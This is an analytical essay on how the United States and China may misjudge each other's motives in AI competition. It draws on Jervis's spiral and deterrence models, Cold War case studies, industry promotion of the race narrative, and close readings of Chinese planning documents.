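A government that sees a rival investing heavily in AI can respond with threats or reassurance. The better response depends on the rival's motives, which the build-up alone rarely reveals. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways governments get this wrong. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, summarizes his account.

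In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival because it expects this to improve the rival's behaviour. But the rival seeks security, so the pressure frightens or angers it, and it widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The first state concludes that it was too mild and adds pressure, and two states with only minor differences can end up close to war.

In the deterrence model, the mistake is making concessions to an ambitious rival. The rival concludes that its threats worked and demands more. If the state that conceded later makes a serious threat, the rival may not believe it and may go too far.

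| | Security-seeking rival | Ambitious rival |
|---|---|---|
| State threatens | Rival takes fright and speeds up | Rival holds back |
| State reassures | Rival slows down | Rival takes the concession and wants more |

During the Cold War, supporters of the spiral and deterrence models accused each other of bad morals and bad methods. Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that their actual disagreement was about what the Soviet Union wanted. Spiral theorists assumed, with little evidence, that it was a frightened power content with its position.

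Evidence often fails to settle disputes about a rival's motives. In a hypothetical case, two American analysts see the Chinese government gather much of the country's computing power into a few state-run data centres. Beforehand, one was 80 percent sure that China was ambitious rather than frightened and seeking security, and the other was only 20 percent sure. They agree that an ambitious government would take this step 90 percent of the time and a frightened one 80 percent of the time. The first analyst should then become 82 percent sure and the second 22 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same fact, yet one will still recommend threats and the other reassurance. To bring the second analyst above 50 percent, the step would have to be more than four times as likely under an ambitious government as under a frightened one.

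The results of a policy can also be inconclusive. Suppose two analysts disagree about whether China wants to race for AI leadership. If China speeds up after an American threat, the analyst who believes it wants to race will think the threat was too weak, while the other will think the threat caused the acceleration. If China slows down, the first will credit the threat and the second will say that China never wanted to race.

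MIT OpenCourseWare suggests some ways to choose between threats and concessions. Threats are safest against a state that knows it wants more than it admits, because it will read any concession as weakness. Firmness is more dangerous towards aggressive states that sincerely forget their own aggression, as Germany did under Kaiser Wilhelm II. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, since a strong state is more likely to think its threats produced them, and when the thing conceded adds to the rival's power. Selling a rival the most advanced AI chips is therefore a riskier way to reassure it than setting up a crisis hotline, because the chips could help train the models that a later bid for dominance would need.

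Some conflict spirals involve no error. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception and distinguish these from tragic spirals, in which states really do threaten each other's security. The formal model of mutual fear, in which two states judge the odds correctly and race anyway, is close to a tragic spiral. Better knowledge of a rival's aims helps mainly with spirals driven by misperception.

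### Where the errors come from

Jervis found that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous and they hold those beliefs confidently. In an experiment he cited, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman tested how people recognised playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit. People took longer to recognise the miscoloured cards and sometimes saw them as normal.

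Jervis did not consider this habit irrational. Scientists also keep a well-supported theory when a few observations contradict it, and would make no progress otherwise. Nor did he think that people who turn out to be right are always more open-minded. Winston Churchill, for example, did not test each Nazi action against the appeasers' explanations. A view that later proves wrong may have had as much evidence behind it at the time as the correct one. Still, Jervis thought leaders more often err by clinging to an established view than by abandoning it too easily.

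Leaders tend to cling to the belief that a rival wants what they would want in its place. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* compares the resulting mistakes to the tale of Br'er Rabbit, who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he wants to be. States rarely welcome a punishment, but they may mind it much less than the state imposing it expects.

Several China specialists think Americans are making this mistake about AGI. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that Americans treat reaching AGI as a heroic story about one laboratory or system opening a new era, and that he does not find this in most Chinese discussion. Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led sprint would require. The lack of such a move is fairly good evidence that no sprint is under way, because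 large data centres are hard to hide, but it is weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if it came to expect AGI soon.

Chinese officials could make the opposite error. A planner who thinks of AI as something like electricity might not grasp that some American leaders expect one breakthrough to decide who dominates the world. He would then underestimate what Washington might risk to achieve that breakthrough first.

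States also tend to blame their own hostile acts on circumstances and a rival's on its character. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, policymakers underestimate how aggressive their conduct looks, believe the rival forced them into it, and assume the rival knows this. When the rival reacts, they see unprovoked malice and expect it to back down when challenged. Patriotic schoolbooks make this worse by leaving out the harm a country has done to others, so its citizens cannot see why anyone would fear it.

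A related error is to expect threatened states to give in when they are more likely to resist. Two influential American essays of 2024 may depend on this expectation. In one, as Transformer recounts, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described an alliance of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either liberalise in exchange for AI's economic benefits or face militarily superior democracies. In the other, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to gain a healthy lead and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

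Leaders and intelligence agencies often judge a rival's aims from different evidence. Agencies tend to rely on what they can count, while leaders trust impressions formed in person. President Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev four times between 1985 and mid-1988 and became convinced that he was a new kind of Soviet leader. Many American intelligence analysts still suspected that Gorbachev only wanted time to rebuild Soviet strength. Reagan was closer to the truth, but the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, was badly wrong when he came home from meeting Hitler in September 1938 with the impression that Hitler would keep his word.

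American and Chinese leaders have met to discuss AI, while their agencies can count chips and data centres, so leaders and agencies could easily reach different views of how much the other country values AI leadership. People who rely on such counts may also mistake capability for desire. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes John Moolenaar, the chairman of a House committee on China, asking why China is "so desperate" for American-designed chips and answering that AI is transforming war, government and business. China's demand for chips suggests that it values AI, but it is weak evidence that China wants to lead, since a fast follower would need the chips too.

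Governments can also misjudge each other's resolve. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave ordinary citizens profiles of countries in a dispute, varied the details at random, and asked which side was more likely to stand firm. People relied mostly on each country's military capabilities, its stake in the dispute, its signals and its past behaviour. They also judged democracies less resolute than dictatorships. If officials think the same way, Chinese observers may underrate American resolve over AI, and American observers may overrate China's. Stakes are a sensible clue in a territorial dispute, where outsiders can see roughly what each side would lose, but with AI leadership observers have to guess how much each side has at stake.

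These errors matter most when relations are already bad. In a later article on war and misperception, Jervis doubted that misjudgements like those of the past could lead the superpowers into war, because their leaders knew how destructive it would be. But he thought misperception could still make dangerous policies look safe. Late in a deep conflict, it could also make war look inevitable and a first strike look like the only way to limit the damage.

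### The race against a German bomb

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Refugee physicists in the United States saw that Germany had the science to build an atomic bomb and a government that would use one. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The United States organised its own effort as the Manhattan Project in 1942.

Germany dropped out of the race at about the same time. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler decided against a sprint to build a bomb in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists on the German programme thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

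The American scientists overestimated how much Germany was willing to pay for a bomb, though they had not misjudged Hitler's character or the quality of German physics. A bomb in 1946 was worth little to a government that expected the war to end sooner, whereas the United States was rich enough to spend 0.4 percent of its output on the project in 1944 alone. Americans who were prepared to spend that much found it natural to assume that Germans would be too.

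The scientists were still right to press for a sprint given how little they knew in 1942, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes. If they had held back and Germany had built the bomb, the loss would have been immense. But the false alarm also helped the Soviet Union, which used American results its spies had stolen to build a bomb much sooner than it could have alone.

In November 1944, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg captured documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left, soon afterwards, because the project's original purpose had gone. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. It was still at war with Japan, and officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union.

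### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in service in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The United States then had none in service. American experts feared that the Soviet Union might use its lead to blackmail other countries or to destroy American forces in a surprise attack.

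The estimate described what Soviet industry could produce, but in public debate people easily mistook it for a forecast of what the Soviet government would do. Soviet leaders built very few of their first intercontinental missiles, which were clumsy and exposed, and waited for better designs. American spy satellite photographs, which began to arrive in August 1960, gradually revealed this. Analysts had allowed for 100 missiles in 1960, but the United States counted 4 in 1961.

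The Army and Navy both doubted the missile gap, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that officials sidelined them and kept the real state of the Soviet force secret for years. Each service had a stake in the answer, because a missile gap favoured spending on the Air Force, which competed with the Army and Navy for money. John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election. The error could last without anyone lying, because the people with the most alarming view had the most reason to repeat it, and Khrushchev's boasts seemed to confirm it.

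### A Soviet programme that outsiders underrated

These two cases come from an article that warns against believing in arms races, so they were chosen to illustrate one kind of error. Governments have also badly underestimated how much a rival wanted something.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet government then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make civilian medicines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

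One warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent American scientists found the explanation plausible. The American government accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but it and its allies did not understand how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

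Americans had decided that biological weapons were not worth much and found it hard to imagine that Moscow valued them so highly. Soviet officials made the opposite mistake. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had believed the American programme was continuing in secret.

The Soviet Union hid a costly military effort behind a civilian industry for nearly two decades, which makes China's published plans less reassuring. A state that could not hide its data centres could still disguise what it used them for.

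### Who gains from the story of an AI race

Some of those who promote the American belief in a Chinese sprint to AGI stand to gain from it, as some promoters of the missile gap did. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology firms have used the idea of an AI race to influence policy in Washington. Lu set out much of the evidence in Transformer. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.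 The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI."

Defence contractors used the same argument. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in which industry witnesses linked loosely regulated AI with the defence of American values, and several senators then repeated the link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 hearing at which the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked of beating China, while Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". Senators repeating a claim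 after witnesses make it is weak evidence of persuasion, because witnesses also tell senators what they expect them to like. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier episodes in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat.

In the firms' defence, many of their leaders appear to believe what they say. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere, and *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) finds that Altman's and Amodei's early writings show a deep conviction that the winner of an AI race would take everything. Officials did not repeat the story only for public effect either, since Axios reported in January 2025 that members of the Biden administration were even blunter about China in private.

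Firms also disagree about what the race requires. At an event reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su of AMD, which makes such chips, agreed with controls on the most advanced ones but saw a benefit in spreading American technology abroad. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese laboratories, and AMD would like Chinese customers, so each position suits the speaker's company. Commercial interest seems to explain firms' policy preferences better than it explains their belief in a race, which nearly all of them share.

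Firms did not invent the rivalry. Alarm in Washington began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In a review of academic and policy writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks conclude that the idea spread largely because officials and policy commentators saw AI as a matter of national security. Critics object, among other things, that the idea promotes commercial interests.

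Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls the US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction and says the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Even if he is right, talk of a race can help start one. Werner adds that if Chinese leaders believed the talk and thought they could not catch up, they might try to stop everyone's AI development by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan.

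Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of the American AI Action Plan, which refers to a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. The remark suggests how a foreign government's rhetoric could weaken the people most likely to favour restraint, though one remark cannot show that Chinese policy changed.

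### Reading a state through its companies

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Chinese military researchers treated the result as a sign of American power, although the US government had no part in the project and DeepMind was a London company that Google had bought two years earlier.

In the 2025 dissertation *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao measured the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining unaffected cases into an artificial comparison. After AlphaGo, the Chinese military published significantly more on AI than this comparison predicted. Xiao calls the AlphaGo match a "Sputnik moment" and found that researchers in the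 publications consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

More publications are a sign of more interest, but they do not show what China's leaders decided. The timing still helps explain why each country can sincerely believe the other started the race. A Chinese officer could begin the story with AlphaGo in 2016, and an American official could begin it with China's AI plan in 2017.

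*Demonstrating Restraint* uses Xiao's finding to warn that rivals may believe American firms are more closely linked to the government than they are. The belief is understandable, since the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025.

American analysts make the same inference about China with more confidence. *Red Lines* (2026) states that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats Chinese AI systems as instruments of control and competition. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the 2026 American threat assessment describes a coordinated Chinese national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This inference is better founded than the Chinese one about DeepMind, because Chinese firms have legal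 obligations to the state that American firms mostly do not.

A government that can give orders to a laboratory may still tolerate its talk of AGI only because the talk attracts investors and engineers. Cases where the state insisted on something the company did not want are better evidence of the government's aims.

The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a state could fairly easily fake progress in AI and prompt others to spend heavily pursuing abilities that nobody has. An impressive demonstration by a company anxious to raise money could have the same effect without any government planning it, whether or not the company meant to mislead.

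Some of the alarm about China comes from readings of government policy rather than from Chinese or American companies. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group that studies China, describes AGI as a top-priority project of the Communist Party. It traces the project from a Politburo session in 2018, through local programmes in Beijing and elsewhere from 2020, to the national "AI+" plan of August 2025, which it says wrote AGI-linked targets into the country's modernisation goals. According to Transformer, the same plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Both accounts could be literally correct, because a target can relate to AGI without using the word.

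## What official AI doctrines reveal

Officials usually write public AI strategies for several audiences. Ministries and local governments want instructions, investors look for hints about subsidies, and voters want to know that the government has a plan. Rival governments read the strategies too. A government may therefore overstate its interest in AI leadership to attract investment, or understate it to avoid alarming a rival.

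Grand statements are weak evidence of how much a state will give up to lead in AI. In September 2017, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A leader could hardly express a higher valuation, yet Russia has since produced no model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones. Putin may have been sincere, and Russia may have lacked the money, chips and engineers. But anyone who judged Russia's commitment by his words would have expected a far larger effort.

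Documents that instruct officials are better evidence of a government's priorities than speeches, because a government that misleads its own officials undermines its own goals. If China's leaders secretly wanted AGI above all else but told the provinces to put AI into factories, the provinces would mostly put AI into factories. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online discussion of the plan China adopted in March 2026, pointed out that the plan's priorities usually influence which provincial leaders win promotion.

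A government that calls AI vital in its strategy may call a dozen other things vital too, so it matters where AI ranks and which kind of leadership the government wants. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wants his country to become one of the top three AI powers, which it could do without overtaking the United States or China. Other useful checks are whether the government funds its stated aims, whether those aims persist from one document to the next, and whether officials tell each other what they tell foreigners. These checks can mislead. A budget leaves out help that costs the treasury nothing, such as lighter regulation, and officials may have edited an "internal" text before outsiders could read it.

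### American words and American money

The most explicit official American call for a race to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which asked in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program". The commission makes recommendations to Congress but cannot carry them out. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, wrote in The Wire China that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than many of the people advising and lobbying it. They thought the administration cared more about keeping American chips, models and software dominant around the world.

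The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly fits that description. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a Stanford University collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa quotes its aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That aim covers technology in general, and the administration mainly pursues it by removing rules that might slow companies down. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to dominate, but not that it has chosen AGI as the way to do so.

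The administration has been slow to act on some parts of the plan, including its call to examine the best Chinese models for threats to national security. According to *Red Lines*, the Commerce Department had published only three such assessments by June 2026, all weeks or months late. If the administration urgently feared Chinese models, prompt testing would have been one of the cheapest ways to act on that fear.

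The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is more aggressive. Hegseth declared that speed wins and merged several overlapping innovation offices to move faster. The Cipher Brief says "the budget did not follow" and accuses Washington of cutting the agencies and funds needed to act on its words, though it gives no figures for military AI spending. Rendall and colleagues add that the government's effort to dismiss recent hires in early 2025 covered most federal employees working on AI.

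Public spending is a poor measure of how much the United States values AI leadership, because private companies pay for most American AI development. Washington helps them largely by limiting regulation, which raises the risk of accidents, and that risk appears in no budget. A foreign analyst who looked only at public spending would underestimate how much the administration was willing to give up for speed.

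President Trump's statements changed during 2026. In September he insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China and played down calls to slow development. On 20 November, the day after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) also quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super".

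Someone who wants to stay ahead and also fears an accident could say all of this without contradiction. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given a reason for combining the two, saying Washington could have useful talks with Beijing about AI "because we are in the lead". If that is the administration's view, it values the lead partly as bargaining power, and Chinese concessions on safety might persuade it to accept more restraint. But a Chinese official could also take the remark to mean that the United States would lose interest in talks if it lost its lead, or that it would negotiate only on its own terms.

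### One Chinese term with three translations

Much of the argument about China's aims depends on the meaning of the term 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence" and the first two mean "general" or "for general use". The researcher Fynn Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context.

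How the term is read affects how much Beijing seems to value being first. If it means AGI, the Communist Party's leaders have endorsed a goal that some of them may think would bring great gains to whoever reached it first. If it means general-purpose AI, they have endorsed systems like ChatGPT, which can do many jobs instead of one, and a country that got those a few months late would lose much less.

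The term has appeared in some of China's main planning documents but not in others:

| Date | Document | Treatment of 通用人工智能 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Its mathematical models and theory are a research topic |
| April 2023 | Summary of a Politburo meeting | Officials should attach importance to developing it and to preventing risks |
| August 2025 | "AI+" plan, also called AI Plus | No mention |
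| March 2026 | Government work report for the year | No mention |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan to 2030 | Officials should "explore" ways to develop it |

The 2023 statement carried the most authority because it came from the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials at the top of the party. Heide called the change in wording a clear policy shift. State media then explained the term in different ways. The Economic Daily, a government newspaper, described "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which sounds closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot. But an article in the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, only contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and said the general-purpose kind was at an early stage. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites that article in a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and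 a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI.

The ministries' behaviour supports the modest reading. The industry ministry included the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. It described projects using data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, too few to expect to win a race to AGI when leading American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

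Other Chinese organisations do use the term for something like AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has it in its Chinese name, and its task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, avoided the ambiguity by using the English abbreviations AGI and ASI in a Chinese sentence when he called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Formal party documents tend to avoid foreign abbreviations, so the absence of AGI and ASI from them proves little.

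The translation dispute matters less than it first seems for the 2026 plan, because "explore" would be an odd instruction for a programme that leaders thought would decide who dominated the world. The clause takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to the online post that drew attention to it. The post's author found the clause concerning but suspected that the planners didn't really understand what AGI would mean. The author softened this view after a commenter argued for the translation "general-purpose". Another commenter expected misunderstandings in both directions.

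### The case that Beijing is after AGI

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest case, starting with Xi's own statements. In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo that AI was a lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. He urged scientists to enter its "uncharted zones" and seek disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. A government that wanted only to apply existing AI would have less need for new theory. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's success, he again told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage.

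Local governments and state institutions turned these ambitions into programmes. The Beijing institute opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. In 2023 the city published measures on "exploring new paths toward AGI" (Jamestown's translation), such as robots and systems modelled on the brain. Heide adds that the city called its need for computing power urgent, planned to draw on capacity in neighbouring regions, and set up a data partnership with nine initial members. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme dividing the field into five branches.

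Jamestown's most important argument is that Beijing pursues both AGI and the adoption of AI in factories and public services, because adoption brings in money and political support while frontier research gives China control over the underlying technology. Many observers infer from China's enthusiasm for adoption that it does not care about AGI. But if Jamestown is right, a government determined to build AGI would also promote adoption.

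CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. Most of the papers concerned routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. The authors came from many institutions, with the greatest concentration around Beijing, and foreign contributions were not the main driver of the work.

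Much of Jamestown's evidence from 2025 for a race is about adoption. Jamestown is right that adoption is compatible with a race, but that does not make it evidence of one. It counts the AI agents and general models in the "AI+" plan as "applied AGI", but by that standard almost any government programme using modern AI would qualify. It also concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018.

Local programmes are ambiguous evidence of national priorities because local officials want to please the centre. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet targets, often without regard to demand. Some may have added "general AI" to their plans for the same reason. CSET's papers show what interested Chinese scientists before ChatGPT, but governments everywhere fund research they don't expect to need soon.

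### The case that adoption comes first

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China is not racing towards AGI. They report that most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and regard today's methods as promising but probably insufficient to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They want AI to raise productivity so that the economy can stop relying on cheap exports.

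The writer Johanna Costigan makes a similar point in DigiChina's collection by comparing two government documents from March 2026. General AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the work report for the current year. She infers that officials consider it worth pursuing over the long term but not urgent. That seems right, because a government expecting a decisive breakthrough within two years would include it in the work report, unless it was hiding its intentions.

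ChinaTalk's Skeptic finds that the Chinese government has put little money into AGI. Its celebrated AI "megaproject", which followed the 2017 plan, spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. The Skeptic also points out that Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public. This is good evidence that Beijing values political control over speed in releasing products, but weaker evidence about research, since a company can go on training better models while it waits for a licence.

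Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese laboratories give away many of their best models, which a state seeking a monopoly would presumably forbid. But Carlos Perez, a security analyst, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not made public, so outsiders cannot be sure how good they are.

Beijing's silence about AGI is strong evidence that it isn't racing to build it only if a racing government would probably mention it. The same reasoning applies when a plan does mention general AI. Suppose an analyst starts out 30 percent sure that Beijing wants to reach AGI first (the numbers here are invented). A government with that aim might have a 95 percent chance of mentioning general AI in a five-year plan. A government without it might still have a 60 percent chance, because these plans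 mention nearly every promising technology. After reading a plan that mentions general AI, the analyst should be about 40 percent sure.

The one-year report's omission of the subject should then lower the estimate that Beijing is racing. If a racing government would leave it out 30 percent of the time and any other government 80 percent of the time, the analyst ends up about 20 percent sure. But if the analyst thinks a racing government would leave it out 70 percent of the time to avoid alarming Washington, the estimate falls only to about 37 percent. Two analysts who disagree only about Beijing's candour could therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same omission.

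ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic but said it would change its mind if it saw a radical centralisation of resources or a change of tone in public statements. There has been some movement towards centralisation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the Asia Society, reports that the 2026 plan calls for national computing hubs, for exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, and for continued work on a national network that pools computing power. Schaefer sees the network as a way to send work to underused data centres and get more out of scarce chips. That is nearly the opposite of gathering the chips in one place to train a giant model. The ultra-large clusters could serve either purpose, so it would be important to watch how they are used.

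ChinaTalk's description of AI as one priority among many has become less accurate. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the 2026 plan, compared with six in the previous plan, and *Red Lines* notes that AI now heads the list of frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion. But AI is not among the five fields in which the plan says China should become a "superpower", which are cyberspace, manufacturing, quality, aerospace and transport. In September 2026, China National Radio listed AI, basic research and quantum technology among the subjects the current Politburo had studied as a group.

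The documents therefore support the view that Beijing places a high and rising value on AI, and puts adoption and independence from foreign technology ahead of AGI. The adoption-first reading better describes what Beijing was doing in 2026, but Jamestown's evidence is a good reason not to assume that will last. By funding some AGI research at little cost, Beijing has made it easier to speed up later. If Chinese leaders came to expect AGI soon, they would already have institutes, researchers and plans for larger clusters.

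### What Chinese leaders have said since mid-2026

When addressing foreigners, Chinese officials reject the idea of an AI race. Asked about it on 5 June 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI and that rivalry should not dominate it (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo performance by one country (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, described it as a tool, and said people should always control it.

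Chinese readers had just seen a different emphasis. Three days before the speech, an article by the state news agency Xinhua cited Xi's 2018 remark about winning the initiative in global technological competition. It also quoted his call to concentrate on applications and on mastering advanced chips, and to use the "new whole-nation system", in which the state mobilises companies, universities and laboratories behind a shared goal. Chorzempa found similar language in the five-year plan, about storming fortified positions and winning the "strategic initiative" amid fierce international competition.

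The contrast suggests that Xi's international speeches understate how competitive he feels about AI. The competitive passages concern self-reliance, chips and industry, and Xinhua published them, so they do not reveal a secret race to AGI. When the Politburo met on 30 July to plan the economy for the rest of the year, it stressed the "AI+" programme, new forms of "intelligent economy" and better governance, according to the People's Daily. These instructions to officials fit the reading that China puts AI adoption first.

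Beijing does openly seek one kind of leadership, in setting the rules for AI. Premier Li Qiang announced a global action plan for AI governance at the 2025 conference, and a year later Xi celebrated the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and new centres for applying AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see China's interest in governance as an opening for cooperation with Washington. *Red Lines* describes the 2025 plan as an effort to make state sovereignty the basis of global AI rules and to extend the party's domestic system of control. Either way, success would depend on how many countries joined and used Chinese technology, and China could achieve much of that without the best models.

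In mid-November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a text warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. According to jacquesthibs, some readers may take the text as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down.

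Qiushi's warning that AI could develop goals counts against the idea that everyone in Beijing sees AI as a new kind of electricity. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued that fear of extinction from AI presupposes belief in extremely powerful AI. That belief makes AI leadership seem more valuable, but it also makes rushing seem more dangerous. Because Qiushi emphasised the danger, its warning is at least as much a sign of caution as of ambition.

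Two days after the warning appeared, Xi (2026) mentioned AI only briefly in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, alongside trade, innovation and green growth. He praised China as a place to test new technology, citing factory and farm robots, autonomous driving and drone delivery. He was courting foreign business leaders, so he had little reason to bring up superintelligence even if he was thinking about it.

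### How American statements look from Beijing

Chinese officials seem to view American AI policy as an attempt to protect a lead. In Shanghai, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but Chinese diplomats regularly make this complaint about American export controls.

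Even an American call for restraint can arouse suspicion. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Two days later, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported how Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to such calls from laboratory chiefs. Guo said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. His answer does not show whether Beijing doubted the danger or suspected American companies of wanting to halt the race while they were ahead.

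Yet Beijing does not object to all calls for caution. Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, had asked the world's leading AI companies in July to develop their systems prudently and add guardrails. Since most of those companies are American, this was in part a request for American restraint. Beijing may welcome limits agreed between governments but distrust the same limits when an American company proposes them.

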